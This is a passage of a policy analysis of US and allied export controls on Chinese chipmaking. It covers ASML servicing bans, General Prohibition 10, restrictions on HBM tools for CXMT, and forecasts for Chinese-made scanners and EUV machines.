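The risk of technology transfer also depends on whether the ban works. If the scanners soon failed, Ascend production would suffer and China would have fewer running machines to collect data from. If Chinese engineers kept them running, they could continue collecting data, and the ban would do little to reduce output. The worst result for Washington is therefore the one Fouquet predicts, in which another company quickly takes over the servicing and learns from doing it.

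This harm would be long-term. According to Reuters, Aishengna planned to build about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and its machine still needed more testing. Better knowledge of ASML's designs could improve later models, but it would hardly add to Ascend output before 2029. A government that cares mostly about the next two years should give the objection less weight than one that wants to preserve ASML's lead into the 2030s.

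A narrower ban would reduce the risk somewhat. The Center for Technology & Statecraft proposes cutting off parts and maintenance only for scanners in advanced fabs, while ASML continues to service the rest. However, the advanced fabs could then get spare parts from fabs making older chips, along with local engineers who had worked there beside ASML's staff.

### General Prohibition 10

In 2024 American officials planned to ask the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing some machines in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The US wants ASML to stop servicing its advanced chipmaking tools*. The MATCH Act would ban such servicing, TNW reports, but McGuire thinks BIS could act under an existing regulation.

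General Prohibition 10 of the American export regulations forbids anyone to buy, sell, move, finance, use or service an item covered by the regulations if they know that a violation involving that item has occurred or is about to occur. Unlike the existing servicing rule, it applies to foreigners as well as Americans.

McGuire's plan has three steps:

1. BIS issues guidance about every Chinese fab that has a Footnote 5 mark on the Entity List.
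2. The guidance concludes that these fabs have probably acquired tools or parts in violation of export controls, or will probably make chips in violation of them.
3. Any company, wherever it is based, then needs a license to service or use chipmaking tools in those fabs. BIS could exempt countries that adopt equivalent restrictions of their own.

BIS has already used the prohibition against Ascend. On May 13, 2025, it warned companies in the United States and abroad that advanced Chinese chips, including several Ascend models, had probably been developed or produced in violation of American rules, according to *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025). Anyone who used or serviced such a chip therefore risked breaking the law.

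Scanners are a harder case than Ascend chips. The chips are the product of the suspected violation, but ASML shipped many of its scanners legally from the Netherlands, which BIS exempts from its foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools. American regulations may not cover those machines at all. BIS would have a stronger case if a Chinese company had bought a scanner and then passed it to a listed fab without a required license. McGuire's other argument is that the fab will make illegal chips, but this concerns the chips more directly than the machine ASML is repairing. ASML could challenge the guidance on these points, although it has American suppliers and an American subsidiary and might prefer to comply.

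The plan's list of fabs also limits its effect. SMIC's main advanced fabs would lose support, but CXMT isn't on the Entity List and Hua Hong had no Footnote 5 designation, so ASML could keep servicing their scanners. Huawei's memory supply would be largely unaffected, and Huawei could move some logic production to Hua Hong or to its own unlisted fabs. BIS could also do little about Chinese service companies, because adding them to the Entity List would not stop them from repairing scanners with parts already in China.

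Guidance has one advantage over a negotiated ban: speed. BIS could issue it without notice, leaving fabs no time to stock up on parts. The obstacle may be political. BIS was preparing tougher rules against even the servicing ASML is allowed to do, but Fudzilla reported in December 2025 that the trade truce with China had left the future of those rules unclear.

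## Restricting the tools for memory and packaging

People told Reuters in October 2026 that Chinese AI chipmakers could make more chips if they had more advanced memory (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production as only 20% to 30% of chips work*). In September, Huawei and three rivals raised their prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose. If memory is the scarcest part of an Ascend chip, restricting the machines that make HBM could reduce output sooner than restricting SMIC's scanners.

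### How a memory maker builds HBM

HBM starts as DRAM wafers. The main addition is vertical copper wires through each die, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), which let a stack of dies work as one memory.

1. An etching machine makes holes in the wafer, 3–5 micrometers wide and up to 100 deep.
2. Deposition machines line the holes and fill them with copper.
3. The manufacturer tests the dies, glues the wafer to a carrier so that it won't break, and grinds it down to about 50 micrometers.
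4. A dicing machine cuts the wafer into dies.
5. A bonding machine joins 8 or 12 dies on top of a base die, which routes signals in and out of the stack.
6. Inspection machines look for misaligned or cracked dies, and the manufacturer tests the finished stack.

*How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) describes two common ways to bond the dies. Samsung and Micron press them together one at a time with a film between them. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a molding compound, which is faster and carries heat away better. CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method, but thin dies warp more easily that way, and SK Hynix has an exclusive deal with the Japanese supplier of its compound.

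The table is based on Epoch AI's list of stacking tools, with Hanmi added from Patel and colleagues.

| Step | Main toolmakers | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes | Lam, Tokyo Electron | On Lam's machines but not Tokyo Electron's |
| Filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafer | DISCO, Accretech | Few |
| Gluing it to a carrier | EV Group, SUSS MicroTec, DISCO | None |
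| Cutting out the dies | DISCO, Panasonic, KLA, Plasma-Therm | None |
| Bonding with solder | Hanmi | Sources disagree |
| Bonding copper to copper | Besi, EV Group, Applied Materials | None |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto, Camtek | None |

The controls focus on the early steps. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists etching, deposition, lithography and inspection tools among the 24 types that BIS added in December 2024, but no bonding or dicing tools. Patel and colleagues say that Hanmi's bonders are restricted, while Zakaria says no controls apply to HBM bonding equipment. Both could be right if the restriction applies only to companies marked Footnote 5 on the Entity List. For those companies, the American rules cover a much longer list of equipment codes, which Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology* sets out.

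### CXMT's expansion

CXMT could process about 265,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2025 but used only about 5,000 of them for HBM, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. They expect CXMT to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000, out of a total capacity of 500,000, at the end of 2028. Its share of the world's HBM wafers would rise from 1% to 12%. Borecraft's blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* gives a much higher figure of 60,000 wafers a month shifting to HBM3.

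These are outside forecasts, and CXMT has commercial reasons to go more slowly. Ordinary DRAM currently earns it a higher margin than HBM and holds more than three times as many bits per wafer. CXMT's listing prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues forecast fast growth partly because they expect the government to push for it. CXMT can afford the expansion. Within a week of its July 2026 listing, it was worth $523 billion, more than any other Chinese company, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready for the spotlight* (2026).

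Low yield is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies work and that 70% of stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. Reuters' sources put the yield for the newer HBM3E at 20–30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. By Wang and colleagues' figures, CXMT loses more at the wafer stage than in stacking, which they call the major obstacle. Doubling the share of good dies to 70% would double its output, while raising the assembly yield to 90% would add only 29%. Restrictions on etching, deposition and inspection tools for DRAM wafers could therefore do more to keep yields low than restrictions on bonders.

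CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities by August 2026 and planned to expand production in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. In testing, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. That could be a problem for the Ascend 950DT, which gets 1 TB/s from each of its four stacks, while a standard HBM3 stack provides about 0.8 TB/s. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 may therefore be too high, unless the custom memory that Huawei and CXMT are developing is faster than standard HBM3.

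In *High-Bandwidth Memory*, Grunewald and Akula (2026) estimated that China could make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, enough for 600,000 AI chips. They call the units dies, but their arithmetic only works if they mean stacks (7 million stacks ÷ 8 per chip × 70% packaging yield = 612,500 chips). Epoch AI's estimate implies only about 1.5 million stacks. Timing could explain most of the difference, because Epoch AI's assumptions about when wafers become chips reduce its estimate by three quarters.

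Controls on lithography also limit how good CXMT's memory can become. Zakaria thinks CXMT can advance two more DRAM generations with immersion scanners, as Micron did, but will then struggle without EUV. It could probably make a slower version of HBM4, but HBM4E would be difficult. Samsung and SK Hynix were sending customers samples of HBM4E by mid-2026, according to The Investor.

### Why CXMT could stockpile tools

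CXMT is still not on the Entity List. It is on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, which blocks defense contracts but not commercial sales, and it has sued to be removed, according to The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list*. Countrywide controls still apply to CXMT, and American suppliers should also need a license for anything they send to a CXMT building that makes HBM, because BIS counts DRAM with more than 3,000 TSVs per die, which includes HBM, as advanced. But neither the Entity List nor that end-use rule stops CXMT from buying uncontrolled Japanese and Dutch tools.

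Grunewald and Akula attribute CXMT's absence from the Entity List to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron. American politicians have pushed to add it since at least May 2025, when the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer (2025) also asked in a letter for the foreign direct product rule to apply. In June 2026 CXMT was among the companies awaiting a decision (MEXC, *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton wants to go further and shut CXMT out of the American market (Seyfferth, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*, 2026), though a ban on its sales would not by itself stop it from buying tools.

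CXMT used the time to buy equipment. It stockpiled in 2024 because it expected to be listed, and when it wasn't, it could keep buying. Patel and colleagues also point out that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to place rush orders. CXMT can still get leading TSV equipment from Japan. One analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite concludes that CXMT probably has enough tools for HBM production through 2026 or 2027.

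American rules are stricter for some smaller producers. XMC has a Footnote 5 designation, although the licensing policy that applies to it is fairly permissive. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. By 2030, Epoch AI expects meaningful output from SwaySure and from Fujian Jinhua, which the 2018 sales ban nearly destroyed. XMC's parent company, YMTC, reportedly plans to use about half of a new fab for DRAM and is working on HBM. A listing that covered only CXMT would leave these companies room to grow, just as CXMT grew after Jinhua's collapse.

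### What a one-year delay would cost Huawei

Suppose new restrictions hold CXMT's HBM capacity at 30,000 wafers a month throughout 2027, and its planned growth then resumes a year late. Without the restrictions, capacity would have risen steadily from one year-end figure to the next.

If a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, CXMT and XMC will supply Huawei with about 94,000 wafers for chips finished in 2026. Epoch AI expects 240,000 Ascend 950DTs from these wafers, or about 2.5 chips per wafer. It assumes that Huawei will get 70% of CXMT's HBM in 2027 and 65% in 2028. The table is based on the assumptions that XMC's output is unaffected and yields don't change.

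| | Chips finished in 2027 | Chips finished in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers, as planned | 385,000 | 726,000 |
| CXMT's HBM wafers, with the delay | 334,000 | 411,000 |
| Ascend 950DTs, as planned | 770,000 | 1.36 million |
| Ascend 950DTs, with the delay | 680,000 | 850,000 |
| Loss | 90,000 (12%) | 510,000 (38%) |

Most of the loss comes in the second year, because chips finished in 2027 mostly use wafers that CXMT starts before the capacity gap has grown much. If yields doubled by 2028, the loss that year would also double, to about 1 million chips. Huawei plans to be making the Ascend 960 by then, which will probably need more memory per chip, so Huawei would lose fewer but more powerful chips.

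A similar delay at SMIC would probably not reduce the number of chips Huawei could make. To make 1.36 million 950DTs and another 750,000 950PRs in 2028, Huawei would need about 106,000 logic wafers in the middle yield case, or about 9,000 a month. SMIC could supply that even if its advanced capacity stayed at 20,000 wafers a month, the lowest estimate, as long as the government gave Huawei priority. Huawei would run short of logic dies only if yields were also poor. At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, it would fall about 250,000 chips short even if it got all 20,000 wafers a month.

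### Whether restrictions could cause such a delay

A ban on general DRAM tools would not be enough to limit CXMT's HBM production. HBM will take less than a tenth of CXMT's wafers at the end of 2026, and CXMT could reach its 2028 target with 29% of its existing DRAM capacity. The ban would have to cover the equipment that converts an ordinary DRAM line to HBM, mainly tools for making TSVs. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT had not yet installed this equipment and that targeted sanctions could slow the conversion "massively."

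It may already have many of the tools it needs. If its stockpile lasts through 2027, the freeze would begin a year later, at 55,000 wafers a month, and the loss in 2028 would be about 150,000 chips instead of 510,000. Restricting spare parts and servicing could affect the stockpiled tools too, but the ban on American support for YMTC's advanced fabs had only a temporary effect.

Packaging tools are harder to restrict than scanners because more companies in more countries make them. At least half a dozen companies make wafer-dicing machines, and makers of other packaging tools include EV Group in Austria, SUSS MicroTec in Germany and Camtek in Israel. Washington would need cooperation from governments outside the present agreement with Japan and the Netherlands, or have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies.

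Chinese companies can also divide up the work. Western memory makers form the TSVs and stack the dies themselves, while JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to do both for CXMT. If BIS listed only CXMT, JCET or Tongfu could buy the tools and process CXMT's wafers. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend countrywide controls.

Older or slower machines can replace some restricted ones. A packaging plant can make up for a bonder that works at half speed by buying two, whereas a fab can't print finer lines by running an old scanner slowly. Patel and colleagues think using older bonders adds little to the cost. Chinese toolmakers also offer equipment for making through-silicon vias (TSVs). AMEC advertises a machine that etches holes for them as narrow as 1 micrometer, finer than current HBM requires. Naura sells etching, deposition and cleaning tools for HBM, though Tom's Hardware says it is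 unclear whether companies such as CXMT have approved them for mass production.

The best targets are therefore the tools for making TSVs and those that raise the yield of DRAM wafers. American and Japanese companies dominate both groups, so an American ban would achieve little unless Japan joined it.

### Falling back on slower memory

Huawei could respond to an HBM shortage by making more 950PRs, as it did in 2026. The 950PR uses the same logic dies as the 950DT, so the total number of Ascend chips and their rated computing power might not fall. But the 950PR has only 40% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth, so it generates answers much more slowly.

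If a chip has to read 80 gigabytes of parameters from memory at each step, each step takes at least 20 milliseconds on the 950DT and at least 50 on the 950PR.

To replace the bandwidth of the 510,000 missing 950DTs, Huawei would need about 1.28 million 950PRs. They would hold 3.3 times as much memory in total (128 gigabytes each instead of 96), but CXMT would need roughly the same number of wafers because a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds over three times as many bits. SMIC would have to supply about 38,000 more logic wafers, which is 5% of its yearly capacity if it can make 60,000 a month, or 16% if it can make 20,000. Data centers would also need more electricity and networking equipment to run two and a half chips in place of each 950DT.

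Controls on HBM tools could make China's AI chips less useful without reducing their number. They would also make SMIC's capacity more valuable to Huawei, so controls on memory tools and logic tools would reinforce each other. The HBM controls could have less effect if better algorithms led to models that depend less on memory bandwidth.

### Bonding tools and LogicFolding

Huawei also wants to use bonding tools to improve its logic dies. SMIC can't shrink transistors much further without EUV, so Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This splits a circuit between two dies, and some signals take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one. The solder bumps used in most HBM are too large for this. Huawei needs hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads on the two dies directly.

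Huawei's 2026 Kirin phone chip is the first to use LogicFolding, though only for part of the circuit. Huawei reports that density rose by 54%, from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimeter of chip area. It aims for 400 million in 2031. The first Ascend with the technique, the 990, is due in 2030.

Large dies are much harder to stack. If 70% of 137-square-millimeter Kirin dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two good dies. Epoch AI estimates that, at the same defect density, about 1% of two-die stacks would have two good dies if each die were 800 square millimeters. The same calculation gives 12% for dies the size of those in the Ascend 950. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and heat is harder to remove from a stack.

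The choice of bonder affects these losses. EV Group's machines join two whole wafers, so good dies often end up attached to bad ones. Machines from Applied Materials and the Dutch company Besi place individual dies that have already passed a test. With these machines, the yield for dies the size of the 950's could be closer to 35% than 12%, before counting bonding failures. A ban on die-to-wafer bonders might therefore hurt a folded Ascend more than a folded phone chip.

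Grunewald and Akula want controls on hybrid bonding, mainly because future HBM will probably need it. Using it for HBM or LogicFolding wouldn't change Ascend output much by 2028, and LogicFolding might never increase the number of chips, since each one would need more logic silicon. But China is already buying the tools. Chinese customers provided 45% of Besi's revenue in the final quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half, according to Epoch AI, though these figures don't show how much of the equipment was for Huawei's suppliers. Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. If governments wait until Huawei is ready to make the Ascend 990, its suppliers may already have the bonders they need.

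## How soon Chinese-made tools could replace imports

A ban on foreign tools can limit Ascend production only until Chinese tools are good enough to replace them. Chinese companies already sell etching, deposition and cleaning machines in large numbers. Their immersion scanners are only entering fab trials, and their EUV machine is a laboratory prototype.

News reports often confuse prototypes, fab trials and volume production. A prototype shows that a machine can work at all. In a fab trial, a chipmaker runs test wafers through the machine and measures its speed, accuracy and breakdowns. In volume production, the machine processes wafers for sale day after day. Moving from one stage to the next can take many years. ASML began shipping EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese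 DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

### China's share of its own market

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gives two estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of the equipment bought in China in 2023: 9.6% by CSIS's count and 15% by Bernstein's. A later CSIS paper, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, puts the share at 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's 2025 target of 30%. The jump from 2023 to 2024 is so large that the sources probably count different things.

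Falling imports may explain some of the rise in Chinese toolmakers' share in 2025. James reports that China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024 and less the next year. If spending fell by 10%, for example, a rise in share from 25% to 35% would mean that Chinese toolmakers' sales grew by 26%, from $12.4 billion to $15.6 billion, while their share grew by 40%.

The shares in the table come from China's semiconductor industry association, as James reports them.

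| Type of tool | Chinese makers | Chinese share of purchases, 2025 | Most advanced stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | AMEC, Naura | over 40% | Volume production |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech | over 40% | Volume production |
| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | no separate figure | Volume production |
| Inspection and measuring | Skyverse, SiCarrier | 25% | Volume production, mainly for older chips |
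| Lithography for packaging | AMIES | part of the 18% for all lithography | Volume production |
| Immersion lithography | Aishengna | almost none | Fab trial |
| EUV lithography | a state program that Huawei coordinates | none | Prototype |

The 18% for lithography is a poor guide to immersion scanners, because most of it consists of machines for packaging and older chips. It also seems too high as a share of spending. Chinese companies had 0.2% of the world lithography market in 2025, by the CSET estimate given earlier. If China bought 40% of the world's lithography tools, those companies' sales would equal at most 0.5% of its spending on them. The association may be counting machines instead of money, which would give a cheap packaging machine the same weight as a scanner that costs $70 million.

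### Etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection

Naura, based in Beijing, has the widest range of products. Its revenue was 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times its revenue for all of 2020, though CSIS's industry sources said about 18% of its business was in batteries and solar cells. Triolo (2026), in *Innovation under Pressure*, reports more than 5,000 AMEC etching chambers in customers' fabs at the end of 2024 and about 3,000 from Naura. Triolo criticizes the export controls and relies heavily on unnamed industry sources, but these figures come from the companies.

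Memory makers have given Chinese toolmakers their best opportunity to improve. About half of YMTC's equipment came from American suppliers before the 2022 restrictions, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), and YMTC is now moving toward fabs with mostly Chinese tools. Triolo reports that its third fab will use only Chinese tools. AMEC and Naura can see how their machines behave over months of real production, correct the faults and sell the improved machines to makers of logic chips.

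It is less clear how much of SMIC's 7-nanometer production depends on Chinese tools. Triolo describes Naura's machines as a cornerstone of multipatterning at advanced fabs, and AMEC advertises tools for "5 nm and beyond." But CSIS found in 2024 that fabs used Chinese equipment almost exclusively for older chips, and wrote in a later paper that the recent gains probably reflect older chips too. For example, Naura reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometer production.

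SiCarrier's position is the hardest to judge. At a trade fair in March 2025, it showed about 30 tools for etching, deposition, measurement and testing, and it reportedly had orders worth more than 10 billion yuan. A SiCarrier official told Triolo that most advanced Chinese fabs were using or testing its tools. An executive at a large equipment maker said that, as far as he knew, SMIC and Hua Hong had not adopted them in production. Both statements could be true if the tools were still in trials. Hua Hong's planned 7-nanometer line, which SiCarrier is supporting, should provide better evidence.

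In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software company Empyrean called Chinese toolmaking "small, fragmented, and weak," according to James.

### The 50% requirement

Since late 2025, Chinese authorities have reportedly required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. The rule appears to be unwritten. Triolo thinks it came from the industry ministry, and says officials usually reject proposals below 50% but make exceptions when Chinese tools are unavailable. They apply the rule mainly to memory and older logic chips, and give advanced fabs considerable leeway. *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (Electronics360, 2026) cites a TrendForce analyst who says officials enforce a minimum share by withholding construction permits.

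The rule would not end China's need for imports even if every fab obeyed it. TrendForce reports that Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on fab equipment to grow from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. If the Chinese share stayed at 35% in 2026, domestic toolmakers would sell about $15.5 billion of equipment that year and foreign toolmakers about $28.8 billion. If the share reached 50% in 2028, each group would sell about $30 billion. That would be nearly double the 2026 sales of Chinese toolmakers, but China would also import slightly more than in 2026.

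The exemption for advanced fabs also limits the rule's effect on Ascend. SMIC can keep buying foreign machines for its most difficult steps as long as foreign governments allow it.

### From SMEE to Aishengna

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been trying to build advanced scanners since 2002. The most advanced of its established products is a dry scanner for 90-nanometer chips. James says this scanner was in mass production by May 2025, but the AI Futures Project found negligible sales. SMEE had planned to finish an immersion scanner for 28-nanometer chips in 2022. In December 2025 it won a government contract for a much older type of scanner, with a resolution of 110 nanometers and an alignment accuracy of 15 nanometers.

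SMEE has had more success with lithography machines for packaging, which print much coarser patterns. In 2025 it moved that business into a new company, AMIES, and according to Triolo, SiCarrier owns half of AMIES. AMIES delivered its 500th machine in August 2025. In November 2026 SMEE presented new machines for fabs and packaging plants. It said that over 90% of the key components in its fab machines were Chinese and that the machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). A high share of Chinese parts would make the machines less vulnerable to export controls, but it doesn't show how finely or reliably they print.

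Yuliangsheng, a newer company affiliated with SiCarrier, made faster progress on immersion scanners. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28-nanometer scanner by September 2025. The *Financial Times* compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which dates from 2008. State-owned Aishengna has since absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

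Aishengna planned to make only about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, though Reuters' source called this mass production. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were to receive the first ones. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that Aishengna had already delivered five. These machines are for testing, and Aishengna has not published their speed or alignment accuracy. JP Morgan pointed out that making a few scanners is very different from making scanners that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

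For Ascend, the quality of these scanners matters more than their number. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap* sets 140 wafers an hour as the minimum speed for high-volume immersion lithography. A scanner that averaged 70% of that speed would make about 860,000 exposure passes a year, so nine could make the 7.7 million passes Huawei needs for the 1.5 million Ascends expected in 2026. Aishengna could therefore build enough scanners for Ascend by the end of 2027, but the scanners would have to align layers accurately enough for 7-nanometer chips.

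Chinese scanners could also help before they reached that accuracy. Patel, Ahmad and Xie estimate that about 20 of the 60 lithography layers in SMIC's process are not critical. If Chinese scanners printed those 20 layers, SMIC could shift up to a third of its ASML scanners' time to harder layers. But 20 Chinese scanners, each printing 140 wafers an hour, would have only about 11% of the capacity of the 90 scanners China bought from ASML in 2024, so they could not replace imports for the whole industry.

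### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor. It can generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. According to Asia Times, the government wants the machine to produce chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

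As of August 2026, there was no report that the Shenzhen prototype had printed a wafer. James describes progress on light sources by two Chinese research teams. One uses a laser to turn tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light, and converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. The other team creates its plasma partly with an electrical discharge and has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's production machines. These are laboratory results, so they don't show how the Shenzhen prototype performs.

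Some people in the industry believe the program is much further along. They told Triolo that the prototype had been finished for almost two years and that SiCarrier had spent a year fitting it into a full production process. In the best case, the program could make small numbers of advanced chips in 2027. Triolo calls this speculative and says that industry observers have seen no independent proof that the machine even generates EUV light. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* recommends caution about all such announcements, noting that rumors of Chinese lithography breakthroughs have circulated for years and proved false.

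The optics are a major obstacle to building an EUV scanner. Engineers can reuse some parts of a DUV scanner, such as its wafer-handling equipment and stage design, but not its lenses, because glass absorbs EUV light. An EUV scanner needs extremely precise mirrors in a vacuum, and tin from the light source can quickly contaminate them.

Even with a working EUV scanner, a Chinese fab would need photoresist for EUV light, nearly flawless masks and machines to write the patterns on those masks. The leading mask-writing machines come from IMS Nanofabrication, which Intel owns, and NuFlare of Japan. Triolo found no evidence of a Chinese company with a comparable machine in production.

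### Whether controls speed up replacement

ASML has called American restrictions on DUV sales counterproductive, and CSIS's paper on localization supports part of that view. Before the controls, Chinese fabs bought only 10–15% of their tools from domestic suppliers, despite years of government pressure, because foreign tools were better. The risk of losing foreign supply gave the fabs a reason to accept worse machines, and Chinese toolmakers gained customers, revenue and experience. CSIS concludes that the controls' main effect was to speed up the adoption of Chinese equipment. Rhodium Group likewise says American controls accelerated China's efforts to replace foreign technology.

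CSIS's earlier paper makes the opposing case, that China was already working to replace foreign tools before the controls. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometer chips by 2020, and for Chinese immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the broad American controls. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers was also already growing very fast, and that growth slowed somewhat after 2021.

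The two papers are less contradictory than they seem, because controls can increase demand for Chinese tools while making them harder to build. The 2022 rules restricted the help that American experts and parts suppliers could give Chinese toolmakers. Which effect is stronger depends on the tool. Etching companies already had usable products, so extra customers helped them a lot, but SMEE had no competitive immersion scanner to sell, so extra demand could not help it much at first.

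CNAS argues that new restrictions would not make China try harder to become self-sufficient, since it has pursued that goal for over a decade. This is persuasive about the government but less so about fabs, because SMIC's managers may support self-sufficiency and still prefer an ASML scanner that spoils fewer wafers.

Because of that preference, @lithos_graphein expects a sales ban to help Chinese scanner makers, and SMEE's history fits this view. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate" a Chinese scanner in its fabs. A toolmaker whose machines aren't used in fabs can't find the faults that appear only after thousands of wafers.

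This argument against a ban has weakened, however. SMIC has already begun testing Chinese scanners, and the 50% rule gives other fabs a reason to buy them even while ASML's remain available. A ban would therefore add to an incentive that fabs already have. It would also leave them with fewer reliable scanners to use alongside the Chinese ones during trials.

Triolo goes further and says relaxing the controls is the only way for Washington to slow Chinese toolmakers. Fabs would probably buy more American machines if they could, but they would still have to satisfy the 50% rule and would know Washington could restore the controls. Relaxing the controls might therefore slow the growth of Chinese toolmakers without returning the market to what it was before 2022.

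### Cutting off components

Governments could also restrict the parts that Chinese toolmakers buy abroad. The December 2024 Entity List additions already stop Naura, Piotech, ACM Research and others from freely buying American components, according to TechNode's *US adds 140 Chinese semiconductor firms to Entity List* (2024). In early 2026 a bipartisan group of House members asked for controls on sales of important components to any buyer in China, as IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export-Control on Chipmaking Tools Bound for China* (2026) reports.

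| Component | What it does | Major makers outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum pumps and valves | Keep air out of etching and deposition chambers | Ebara (Japan), Edwards (Britain), VAT (Switzerland) |
| Radio-frequency power supplies | Create and control the plasma | Advanced Energy and MKS (United States), Daihen (Japan) |
| Gas flow controllers | Measure exact amounts of gas into a chamber | Horiba and Fujikin (Japan) |
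| Scanner lasers | Produce the ultraviolet light | Cymer (United States), Gigaphoton (Japan) |
| Scanner optics | Focus the pattern on the wafer | Zeiss (Germany), Nikon (Japan) |

American controls alone have not stopped Chinese toolmakers. After the 2024 listings, ACM Research forecast that its sales would grow by up to 31% in 2026, and Naura had orders stretching into 2027. Chinese toolmakers can still buy Japanese parts, so cutting them off much more effectively would require cooperation from Japan and, for some parts, from Britain, Switzerland and Germany.

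Scanners are the most vulnerable product. According to James, Aishengna imports many critical parts from Japan, and late deliveries limited its 2026 production. Chinese suppliers reportedly provide the laser and wafer stage for the scanner on trial at SMIC, though Triolo says outsiders can't verify how much of the machine is Chinese. Even if SMEE's figure of 90% applied to Aishengna's scanner, one missing part could delay the whole machine.

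The length of the delay would depend on how long a replacement takes and how many parts the toolmaker has stored:

delay = time to develop a replacement + time for fabs to test it − time covered by stock

Suppose a toolmaker has a year's supply of foreign vacuum pumps, needs a year to adapt its machines to a Chinese pump, and then needs six months for fabs to test them. Its production would stop for about six months. With the same stock and testing time, a scanner part that took four years to develop would cause a delay of three and a half years. These times are illustrative, but delays of less than a year for common etching and deposition tools and one to four years for scanners seem plausible. Even without a complete cut-off, SMEE's first 28-nanometer scanner reached SMIC about three years late, according to Triolo.

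Controls on parts such as pumps, valves and power supplies would be difficult to enforce, because many of them also have uses outside chipmaking. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese buyers have already used chains of intermediaries to hide who is buying parts for China's EUV prototype.

Controls on components would matter most if finished tools were also banned. Wang estimates that adding 20,000 wafers a month of 7-nanometer capacity takes about $3.2 billion of equipment, about a fifth of what Chinese toolmakers would sell in 2026 with a 35% market share. These toolmakers could therefore make enough machines for SMIC if the machines were accurate enough and they could still get the parts. Without component controls, they might replace a large part of the banned etching and deposition equipment within a few years.

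### Credible dates for immersion and EUV machines

Forecasts differ by more than a decade, partly because they describe different achievements.

| Source | Immersion scanners | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Domestic production by 2025 (target set in 2015) | Working chips by 2028 (reported target) |
| Triolo | Mass production from mid- to late 2027, if reliable | Limited use around 2030 in the optimistic scenario, otherwise later |
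| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial use at 7 nm in 2032–2038 | Large-scale commercial use at 5 nm in 2037–2044 |

According to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, UBS based its forecast on Chinese patents for light sources and lasers, which it thought showed technology about as mature as ASML's was in 2004. Patents are a better guide to research than to whether a scanner runs reliably in a fab.

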